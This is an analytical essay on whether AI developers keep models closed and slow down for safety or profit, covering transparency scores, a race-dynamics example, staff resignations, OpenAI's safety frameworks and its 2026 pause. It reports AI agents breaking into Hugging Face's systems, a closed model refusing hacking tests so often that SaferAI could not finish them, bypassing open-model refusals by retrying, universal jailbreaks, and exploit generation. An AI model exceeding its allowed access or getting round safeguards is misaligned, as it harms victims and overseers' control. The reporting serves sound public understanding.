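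SiliconANGLE reported in 2026 that OpenAI's most powerful models were still closed and that Anthropic had not released any open-weight models. Altman had meanwhile become more critical of restrictions on AI. TechRadar reports that he objected to people so nervous about AI's risks that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", and contrasts this with the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI's release policy was nonetheless close to Anthropic's, apart from two open-weight models that were by then a year old.

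### The safety case for closed weights

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sets out the safety case for keeping a model closed in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, screen requests and answers with separate filtering models, ban users, fix weaknesses as people find them, and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options if it publishes the weights, because people can copy the files and run them on private machines.

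Training an open model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably prevent misuse, because someone with the weights can often undo that training easily. Even an unmodified open model may refuse very little. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports on tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

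GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for a page, but newer models have much more serious capabilities. When a web browser's developers fix a security flaw, the corrected code often becomes public before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the correction to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a test in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned such fixes in Firefox into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3's weights are public, so nobody can now withdraw the model.

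Supporters of open weights reply that the safeguards on closed models can be bypassed too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Supporters also argue that people defending against cyberattacks need capable models they can control. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

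The jailbreaks seriously weaken any company's claim that closure is sufficient protection. Closed models still have an advantage, because their developers can fix a flaw once they learn of it. On defence, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI responds that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. His answer seems persuasive for hospitals but less so for large technology companies, which can adopt a new model almost as quickly as a criminal can. The safety case for closure is strong for models with dangerous capabilities, but it gives little reason to withhold a model that adds nothing to what attackers can already download.

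### The case against closed weights

Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's internals, so they have to trust much of what its developer says, and some safety research is impossible without the weights. AISI says open weights enable research, including some by its own team that studies models' internals. Open weights also let users keep their data private and build on a model that its developer can't alter or retire.

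Closed developers can reply that only auditors, not the general public, need access to the weights. A company could let a government institute or a trusted laboratory examine them under supervision, without making them available to criminals. This would answer most of the objection if auditors could choose what to examine and publish what they found. Much of the problem would remain if the company picked its own auditors and could end their access. Publishing the weights isn't a complete remedy either, because developers who do so usually keep the training data secret.

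The other objection is that if only a few companies hold the best models, they have the power to decide who may use them, at what price and for what purposes. Altman accepts this premise, and in his principles he prefers a future in which people hold power in a decentralised way to one in which a "small handful of companies" control superintelligence. But The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he doesn't propose a varied landscape of competing providers. He proposes to give everyone access to AI, which OpenAI could do while remaining a central provider whose terms of service determine how much power its customers have.

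Defenders of closed models can answer that open weights spread power less than they seem to. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs far more hardware than most people own, so most users would still have to rent access. But they could rent it from competing hosts, and no single company could cut them all off. That is a real gain, although training the next model would still take the resources of a large company.

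### What each motive would predict

A developer can keep a model closed for both safety and profit, so its stated reasons can't settle which motive matters more. Its other disclosures are better evidence. A company that kept its weights private purely for safety would still have good reason to publish its risk tests, report incidents, explain its policy on training data, and give auditors access, because outside scrutiny makes accidents less likely. A company that cared only about profit would do these things only if they brought in customers or satisfied a regulator.

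The best evidence of whether a company is secretive for safety or business reasons is how it handles information that would harm the company if published but be of no use to an attacker. Examples are which publishers it paid for data, how it treated the workers who labelled that data, and how people use the model. By contrast, every company likes to publish good capability scores because they are also advertising. A company might hide its training methods and computing budget for safety reasons, to avoid speeding up reckless competitors, which resembles the worry in Sutskever's 2016 email. It might also withhold the full details of a biological weapons test because they could help someone build a weapon.

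Fear of lawsuits is a third possible motive for secrecy about data. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, point out that copyright litigation discourages developers from describing their training data. Secrecy for this reason protects the company rather than the public, though it differs slightly from hiding methods from competitors.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

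Wan and colleagues, a group based mainly at American universities, published the latest edition of the index in December 2025. They scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use afterwards. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, with help from an AI agent that searched for public information. Two researchers independently scored every answer and agreed 89% of the time, and the companies could then contest their scores. A point means only that a company disclosed something, not that the disclosure was true or that the practice behind it was good.

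The average score was 41. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. OpenAI scored 35 for its o3 model, and Anthropic scored 46 for Claude 4.

The table shows the share of available points that four developers earned on the subjects most relevant to motive. The second column is a judgement about whether secrecy about each subject could make anyone safer.

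| Subject | Could secrecy serve safety? | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | DeepSeek (open-weight) | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | Hardly | 8% | 25% | 33% | 17% | 31% |
| Size and make-up of the data | Hardly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 15% |
| Computing power and energy | Perhaps, by slowing reckless rivals | 0% | 0% | 11% | 44% | 26% |
| Basic information about the model | Perhaps, by slowing reckless rivals | 0% | 25% | 0% | 75% | 38% |
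| Risks and risk tests | Only for hazardous details | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model | Only for hazardous details | 80% | 80% | 40% | 20% | 37% |
| Monitoring and incidents after release | Hardly | 71% | 57% | 43% | 0% | 43% |
| Amount and type of use | Hardly | 20% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Who uses the model, and its benefits | Hardly | 14% | 29% | 29% | 0% | 29% |

Neither motive alone explains OpenAI's scores. It did much better than average on risks, safeguards and monitoring. Wan and colleagues note that reporting risks can expose a company to lawsuits, so a purely commercial developer would be reluctant to do it. OpenAI and Anthropic were among only four of the 13 companies that both tested for risks before release and published the results on release, and among only three that published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. They may have been partly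 trying to please regulators or show off how powerful their models were, but Google faced similar pressures and disclosed much less about risk.

OpenAI's secrecy about its data looks commercial or defensive. The company earned one of the 12 points for explaining how it acquired its data, and none for describing the data's size or contents. It's hard to see how revealing which companies licensed text to OpenAI would make an attack easier. Anthropic did only a little better on data, but it disclosed more about use, publishing an analysis of a million conversations with Claude. This suggests that OpenAI could release more usage information without endangering anyone.

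The record on outside access is mixed. OpenAI named the outside parties it had hired to assess risks, which Google and Meta did not. But OpenAI earned none of the four points on access to the model, including one for disclosing a procedure for giving outside researchers free credits, which Anthropic, Google and Meta all did. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic released the code and prompts that would let others repeat its risk tests. Safety concerns could justify withholding them for the most hazardous tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions it used to test its model, and safety concerns couldn't justify that omission.

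Security is also a weaker reason for secrecy than companies sometimes suggest. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google cited security to justify withholding some information. Yet both companies disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft, where secrecy might seem most useful.

IBM and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, show that a developer can disclose much more. Writer scored 72 on the index, with full marks on computing power, while keeping its weights closed. But neither company was at the frontier. IBM put the cost of one of its models at $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7 million to $8 million. Their methods were worth less to competitors than OpenAI's, and their models were probably less dangerous. Stanford HAI, the institute where some of the index's researchers work, concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each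 company chooses to prioritise it. The wide range of scores supports this, but companies with more valuable secrets have stronger reasons not to disclose them.

DeepSeek's scores show that publishing weights does not by itself make a developer transparent. It scored 32 overall, slightly below OpenAI, and zero for monitoring or reporting incidents after release. The five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, but only because of IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs.

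### Has disclosure got worse?

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points from 2024 to 2025. Much of that fall may be due to a harder test. In 2025 the researchers set stricter requirements for several questions, replaced 55 of the 100 with new ones, and left only nine unchanged.

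Rankings are better evidence, since every company faced the same new questions. Among the six companies in all three editions, OpenAI dropped from second in 2023 to fifth in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that fewer companies than before disclosed the stages and aims of their training. Disclosure therefore probably got worse, though by less than the 17-point drop suggests.

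The index covers models from the first half of 2025, and the evidence for 2026 is less complete. Closed developers continued to give some government testers access. AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026, and reported that they had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. According to The Next Web, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, which reportedly doesn't yet cover open ones. The closed developers gave official auditors access, as a safety motive would predict. At least one leading open developer, Z.ai, disclosed less about safety than they did, publishing no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

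European law may soon make it harder to infer a company's motives from its secrecy about training data. Wan and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of this data, with penalties from August 2026. If a company publishes a summary because it has to, that is weak evidence of whether it would have done so voluntarily.

If danger were the only reason for keeping a model closed, that reason would no longer apply once equally capable open models were available. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 on Epoch AI's index when it came out in March 2023, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 152. Publishing GPT-4's weights would therefore give attackers nothing they don't already have, and this is even clearer for GPT-3. But TechRadar lists only the two gpt-oss models as OpenAI's open-weight releases, so both older models have apparently stayed closed.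 OpenAI may have reasons unrelated to safety, such as copyright claims over text that the models memorised, or a lack of interest in supporting old software.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

By December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one on general measures, and the gap was probably wider for hacking. For each open release, Raschka measured how many days earlier a closed model had first reached the same score. The gap was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. These figures don't show a steady trend. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December and was 175 days behind.

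Other measurements give longer gaps. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3.

| Measured by | Date | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability, on average | About 3 months |
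| CAISI | April 2026 | General capability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, on average | About 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compared models on 17 tests and found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private tests. Developers can more easily train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the shortest estimates may understate the gap.

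Two reports from the same month gave very different impressions of Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8, a recent flagship, in a ranking of text models while costing 40% less. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

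A short gap between open and closed models changes the safety case for keeping weights closed but doesn't eliminate it. If one closed developer published its best weights, attackers would gain that level of ability a few months early. Keeping the weights closed delays the spread of the capability but can't prevent it as long as others publish. Defenders can use those months to find and fix flaws with the closed models before attackers have an equivalent without safeguards. AISI makes this argument, but also warns that its measurements don't predict whether open models will soon match the April 2026 jump in hacking ability. The safety case is much weaker for a model no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, because people can already do most of the harm that publishing it would allow.

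The short gap between open and closed models also weakens parts of the case against closed models. Companies that dislike OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms can run an open model that is only slightly worse, so closed developers have less power over their customers than they would with a two-year lead. Safety researchers can study the internals of open models close to the frontier, but those studies can't confirm what a closed developer says about its own model, because a different company trained the open model on different data.

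Developers probably have stronger commercial reasons for secrecy as their lead shrinks. A developer with a three-month lead has more to lose from publishing a useful method than one with a two-year lead, because its competitors can use the method at once. Closed models also face pressure on price. AISI estimated that one long hacking exercise cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Companies that favour open weights have commercial reasons too. SiliconANGLE reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want American developers to publish weights so that they don't lose customers to Chinese ones, and Nvidia sells many of the chips that AI models run on.

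## Does the pursuit of profit weaken safety decisions?

A developer that is three months ahead of its nearest rival gives up half its lead if it spends an extra six weeks testing a model. Critics say the pressure to stay ahead makes commercial developers test too little and release too soon. OpenAI staff worked out much of the theory behind this complaint, and the theory holds up well. But most of it concerns competition, and developers can compete without seeking profit.

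### Who pays for caution

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then working at OpenAI, argue that responsible development can cost a company money it never recovers through higher sales or fewer lawsuits. A careful developer has to test its system, study the likely effects on society, and be willing to delay or abandon a release. It may also have to accept a worse product, as when a maker of self-driving cars limits their speed, or turn down profitable work such as some kinds of facial recognition. Delay costs most when being first is valuable, for instance because early customers find it a nuisance to switch or because good researchers are scarce.

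The developer bears all of these costs, but other people bear much of the harm from a careless release. If a court buys a biased tool for deciding whom to hold before trial, the accused suffer from its mistakes, not the court. Economists call this a negative externality, and companies tend to spend too little on preventing it. A disaster could also do more damage than a developer and its insurer could pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the company no financial reason to prevent losses beyond what they could pay.

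Companies also have commercial reasons to be safe. Customers pay more for reliable products, companies with a bad reputation lose business, injured people sue, and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues think these forces explain why drug companies, which also gain from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. They expect the same forces to be weaker for AI, because customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, developers may not know either, and regulators may move too slowly.

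Some of these forces had grown by late 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by campaigners, says that California's attorney general announced an investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that July, and that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. A company that cared only about profit would therefore want to avoid accidents that the public hears about, especially ones that hurt its customers. It would have much less reason to guard against harms that are rare, enormous or hard to trace.

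Askell and colleagues assume that AI companies care only about profit so that they can study a worst case. They don't believe this assumption, and they warn that treating companies as if it were true can be self-fulfilling.

### A race between two labs

An example with invented numbers shows how competition changes the decision. Two labs are trying to build a system worth 100 to whichever finishes first, and each can be careful or rush. The risk of an accident, which leaves both labs with nothing, is 5% if both are careful, 15% if one rushes and 20% if both do. If there is no accident, a lab that rushes alone has a 90% chance of finishing first, while two labs that make the same choice have equal chances.

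A lab's expected profit is the chance of avoiding an accident, times its chance of winning, times the prize of 100. If both labs are careful, each expects a profit of 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 = 47.5.

| This lab | Its rival | Accident risk | This lab's chance of winning | Expected profit | Chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 5% | 50% | 47.5 | 95% |
| Rushes | Careful | 15% | 90% | 76.5 | 85% |
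| Careful | Rushes | 15% | 10% | 8.5 | 85% |
| Rushes | Rushes | 20% | 50% | 40 | 80% |

A profit-seeking lab does better by rushing whatever its rival does. Its expected profit rises from 47.5 to 76.5 if the rival doesn't rush, and from 8.5 to 40 if the rival does. Two such labs will therefore both rush and expect 40 each, although each could expect 47.5 if neither rushed. Outsiders are hurt much more than the labs, because the labs' expected profits fall by about a sixth while everyone else's risk of an accident quadruples.

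Now suppose a lab values only a safe outcome, whoever wins. Its payoff is 95 if it and its rival are both careful, 85 if only one rushes, and 80 if both rush. This lab does better by being careful, whatever its rival does.

Askell and colleagues list five things that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. One is trust that the other company will be careful. The other four are changes to the payoffs: a company gains more when both are careful, loses less when it alone is careful, gains less when it alone rushes, and loses more when both rush. In the example, trust alone doesn't help, because the lab does best by rushing even if it is certain that its rival will be careful.

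Liability could help, but the sums have to be large. Suppose an accident costs each lab an extra amount in damages, fines and lost business. Against a careful rival, rushing gains a lab 29 and adds ten percentage points to the accident risk, so the extra loss must exceed 290, almost three times the prize, before being careful is the better choice. Against a rival that rushes, the extra loss must exceed 630. Between those two figures, the better choice depends on what the lab expects its rival to do. With an extra loss of 400, a lab should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 52% chance that its rival will be. A start-up worth less than 290 can't lose that much, so even a strict liability law might not deter it.

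The conclusion also depends on how much a lab gains by rushing. If a lab that rushed against a careful rival won only 55% of the time, its expected payoff would be 46.75, slightly less than if it had been careful too. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers because they can copy the pioneer's research. Real developers also meet repeatedly, and one that is caught cutting corners can lose its rivals' cooperation later, so a model of a single race probably overstates the problem.

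OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause makes sense for a lab that values only a safe outcome. Such a lab loses nothing when a careful rival wins, and if it withdraws, the rival has less reason to rush. A profit-seeking lab would never withdraw, because it would get nothing by doing so, while even its worst result from staying in the race is worth 8.5. Askell and colleagues cite the clause as a way to avoid a harmful race, but it applies only to "safety-conscious" rivals, so it doesn't cover a race in which a reckless rival is ahead.

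Labs reply that a careful lab that loses has little influence over what happens next. In the example, a careful lab beats a rushing one only 10% of the time, and otherwise the rusher controls the technology. A lab might reasonably value a rival's safe victory less than its own, say at 70 rather than 100. If both labs are careful, it scores 0.95 × (50 + 35) = 80.75. If it rushes alone, it scores 0.85 × (90 + 7) = 82.45, so it rushes.

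The tipping point is about 74 against a careful rival and about 86 against one that rushes. A lab with no interest in money would therefore race if it thought the world would be about a quarter worse off with its rival in charge. The labs' reply is logically sound, but it relies on each lab's opinion of its own virtue, and every lab can think equally well of itself. Two well-meaning labs that both reason this way produce the same 20% accident risk as two greedy ones.

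### What people inside the companies say

Several people who left OpenAI or Anthropic have described a race much like this one. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at the two companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly." Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

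Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Hubinger stayed in his job. He and Coxon seem to have agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether working at a frontier developer helps.

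Shortly before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt them too much. He added that companies that agreed to hold back together would risk breaking antitrust law, which limits deals between competitors. If he is right, even labs that trust each other may be unable to stop racing unless the law changes.

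Coxon and Benton mainly blame competition. Jan Leike blamed OpenAI's products more directly, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He and Sutskever led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, until both left in May 2024. According to press reports, OpenAI never gave the team the computing power it had promised.

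David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, made a similar complaint in October 2026. He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) adds that he wants frontier developers to be as rigorous as nuclear plants.

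Robinson's most specific criticism is of iterative deployment, which OpenAI adopted after GPT-2. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. This is a strong objection to using trial and error on models that could do irreversible damage. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. That doesn't really answer the objection, because improving after each failure is the practice Robinson was criticising.

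The nuclear comparison also suggests that a better company culture might not be enough. Askell and colleagues report that the nuclear industry's own inspection body is generally considered more successful than a similar scheme in the chemical industry. They suggest this may be because a government regulator can back the nuclear body with sanctions.

OpenAI has also closed teams responsible for safety. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four in about two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment, and Preparedness, which it says OpenAI closed right before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness in 2024, before it removed safety from its mission statement during the restructuring, although the campaigners present the closures as following that change.

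Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work. In *Openness on OpenAI*, Aaronson, then a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote that the company was splitting up the team and merging it into others. Safety researchers may influence products more from inside product teams, but they may find it harder to work on problems that no current product has. Lawfare pointed out at the time that people could find the breakup troubling without believing that AI threatens human survival, because OpenAI had repeatedly said that it might.

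The number of people working on safety matters more than the names of teams. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 staff working on AGI safety were left. He described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. This is one former employee's estimate and does not cover later hiring.

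Brundage, who wrote the 2019 theory with two others, left OpenAI in October 2024, when it disbanded his AGI Readiness team. Obsolete's *End of an Era* interprets his explanation as a complaint that OpenAI had restricted his publications too much, but he did not say OpenAI was less prepared than its rivals.

These accounts come from people who knew the companies well, and Robinson and Leike held jobs in which they would have seen safety work lose out. But the accounts are a skewed sample, because satisfied employees rarely publish essays saying so, and worried employees who stay may keep quiet to protect their careers.

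Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, asked more employees who prioritize safety to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 8 October 2026), he argued that the companies' safety efforts weren't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He wrote that the chief executives are constrained by shareholders, profit and their belief that they are in a race. He said each American company claims it must win because only it would use the technology morally, and he rejected that claim.

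Bengio also noted that Altman and Amodei had just given the UN Security Council speeches very similar to his own, which called for a slowdown. He took their failure to slow down enough as a sign that they don't truly believe they have a choice. That fits the race model, in which a lab can sincerely want everyone to slow down but still refuse to slow down first.

Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. He acknowledged that staff who stay have access to information and resources that outsiders lack. If many safety-minded employees followed his advice, the companies would lose the people most likely to object to a risky launch. His advice makes most sense if those objections rarely succeed, or if the departures put pressure on the companies.

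### OpenAI's two safety frameworks

Written safety policies are easier to compare over time than opinions about culture. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, a policy on its models' most dangerous capabilities, in December 2023. The revised version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks models' ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. Models with "High" capability need adequate safeguards before release, and "Critical" models, which could create an unprecedented kind of threat, also need them during development. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

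Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the April 2025 revision divided safety experts. Some praised its clearer categories. Others objected that OpenAI would no longer test models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and would instead rely on its terms of service and monitoring. Oren Etzioni, a former head of Ai2, wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". An unnamed safety researcher outside OpenAI thought the change was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test in advance.

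The revision also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure really governs OpenAI's decisions.

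The conditions make this clause better than a simple promise to match competitors. It is also reasonable for any one company, because strict safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same capability elsewhere. But every developer can make the same argument, so one reckless release could lower standards across the industry. OpenAI's promise to announce any change helps somewhat, since Askell and colleagues think companies are more likely to cooperate when they can see what their rivals are doing.

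Goldman and Kahn also report that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk. But the new levels describe what a model can do before OpenAI adds safeguards, so a High model isn't necessarily a high-risk release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular use.

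OpenAI's practice may have loosened too. The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If those reports are right, they are better evidence of competitive pressure than any change in wording, because racing to release models leaves less time for review. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

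In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the first, though the comparison is less one-sided than that.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts as severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from one incident |
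| Persuasion and manipulation | Removed in 2025 | Covered, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases |
| Response to the most dangerous capabilities | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Don't release the model while the remaining risk is unacceptable; no duty to halt development |
| Outside testing | Promised where OpenAI thinks it is warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
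| Penalty for breaking it | None in law | Penalties under California law |

The newer framework is weaker on the development and internal use of models, where the Hugging Face incident occurred. It is broader on manipulation and covers much smaller disasters. It also didn't replace the old policy, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) says "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

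Not For Private Gain nevertheless has a good point about penalties. OpenAI made its most demanding promise, to halt development, in the document it can break without a fine. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own safety policies gives them a reason to promise less. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting minimum requirements for those policies.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote to California's governor in favour of stricter rules on independent audits and shutdown controls, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. A company that wants to be careful but fears losing its lead has good reason to ask for such rules, because they would bind its rivals too. But the request commits OpenAI to little until it supports a specific bill or adopts the measures itself.

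### The pause of August 2026

The promise to halt development faced its first real test on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet new security controls.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI had also expanded model monitoring, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

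OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, and a company that put speed above everything would have kept training. OpenAI also acted before it was certain that Astra had reached the Critical level.

But the pause was narrower than the 2025 framework suggests. OpenAI let work on Astra continue where it met the new controls. It could argue that it had specified adequate safeguards, so the duty to halt no longer applied. The campaign Not For Private Gain says OpenAI was improvising those safeguards, because it had promised to update the framework before any model reached this level and hadn't done so. The campaign reports that OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, when the framework was still the April 2025 version.

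OpenAI's commercial and safety motives are also hard to separate. It slowed down a few weeks after the Hugging Face incident, when another breach would have been a commercial disaster as well as a safety failure. The pause shows that the two motives can support the same decision after a public accident, but it is weaker evidence of how OpenAI acts when outsiders can't yet see a risk.

OpenAI has held back models on other occasions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no resistance. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model called Astra 6.1. Transformer, the newsletter that published Bengio's letter, described this as "a good call" in a headline, but added that OpenAI shouldn't be the one making it. These decisions count against the view that profit always outweighs safety, but it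 is hard to tell how much OpenAI gave up without knowing the reasons for each delay and its cost.

### Would a developer without investors be more careful?

Nobody can observe the same developer making the same decisions without a profit motive. The closest comparison is with OpenAI's past. Before it had products to sell, OpenAI held GPT-2 back for nine months, while in 2026 it announced a two-week pause. But the 2026 pause applied to training rather than release, and GPT-2 had few close competitors and no large group of customers waiting for it. The contrast is consistent with profit weakening caution, but changes in competition could explain it equally well.

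Comparing developers with one another doesn't help much either. OpenAI and Anthropic have different legal structures, but both sell access to their models and depend on investors. Coxon made the same accusation against each. Ai2 is a nonprofit, but it has never had a model like Astra to pause.

Organisations without shareholders can also race. OpenAI was still a charity with no outside investors when it wrote in its 2018 Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI. Governments have also raced to build weapons. Bengio recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control, and that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. A desire for security, prestige or influence can drive a race as profit does in the example, and so can a sincere belief that the other side would misuse the technology.

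Profit probably matters most because it makes the AI race larger. A nonprofit that wanted to rush would have struggled to raise the money, as OpenAI found with its early donors. Investors supplied billions because they expected a return. Their money paid for larger models, made each month of delay more expensive, and gave investors a financial interest in how long OpenAI waits.

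## How much power do investors and corporate partners hold?

OpenAI's investors had a financial interest in speed, but they had no vote on who ran the company, because the board of a nonprofit with no shareholders controlled it. Microsoft had no seat on that board, but by November 2023 it had other leverage. It could attach conditions to its money, control the computers OpenAI depended on, and offer jobs to OpenAI's staff.

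### Microsoft's deals with OpenAI

In July 2019, four months after introducing its capped-profit company, OpenAI (2019) announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Microsoft also became its exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI would run its work in its investor's data centres. Brockman wrote that the most obvious way to cover the cost of computing was to build a product, but this "would mean changing our focus". OpenAI would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

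Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in 2020 and invested another $10 billion in early 2023, bringing its total investment to $13 billion. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, observers believe a substantial part of this took the form of cloud computing credits. The chapter also cites an interview in which Altman said OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

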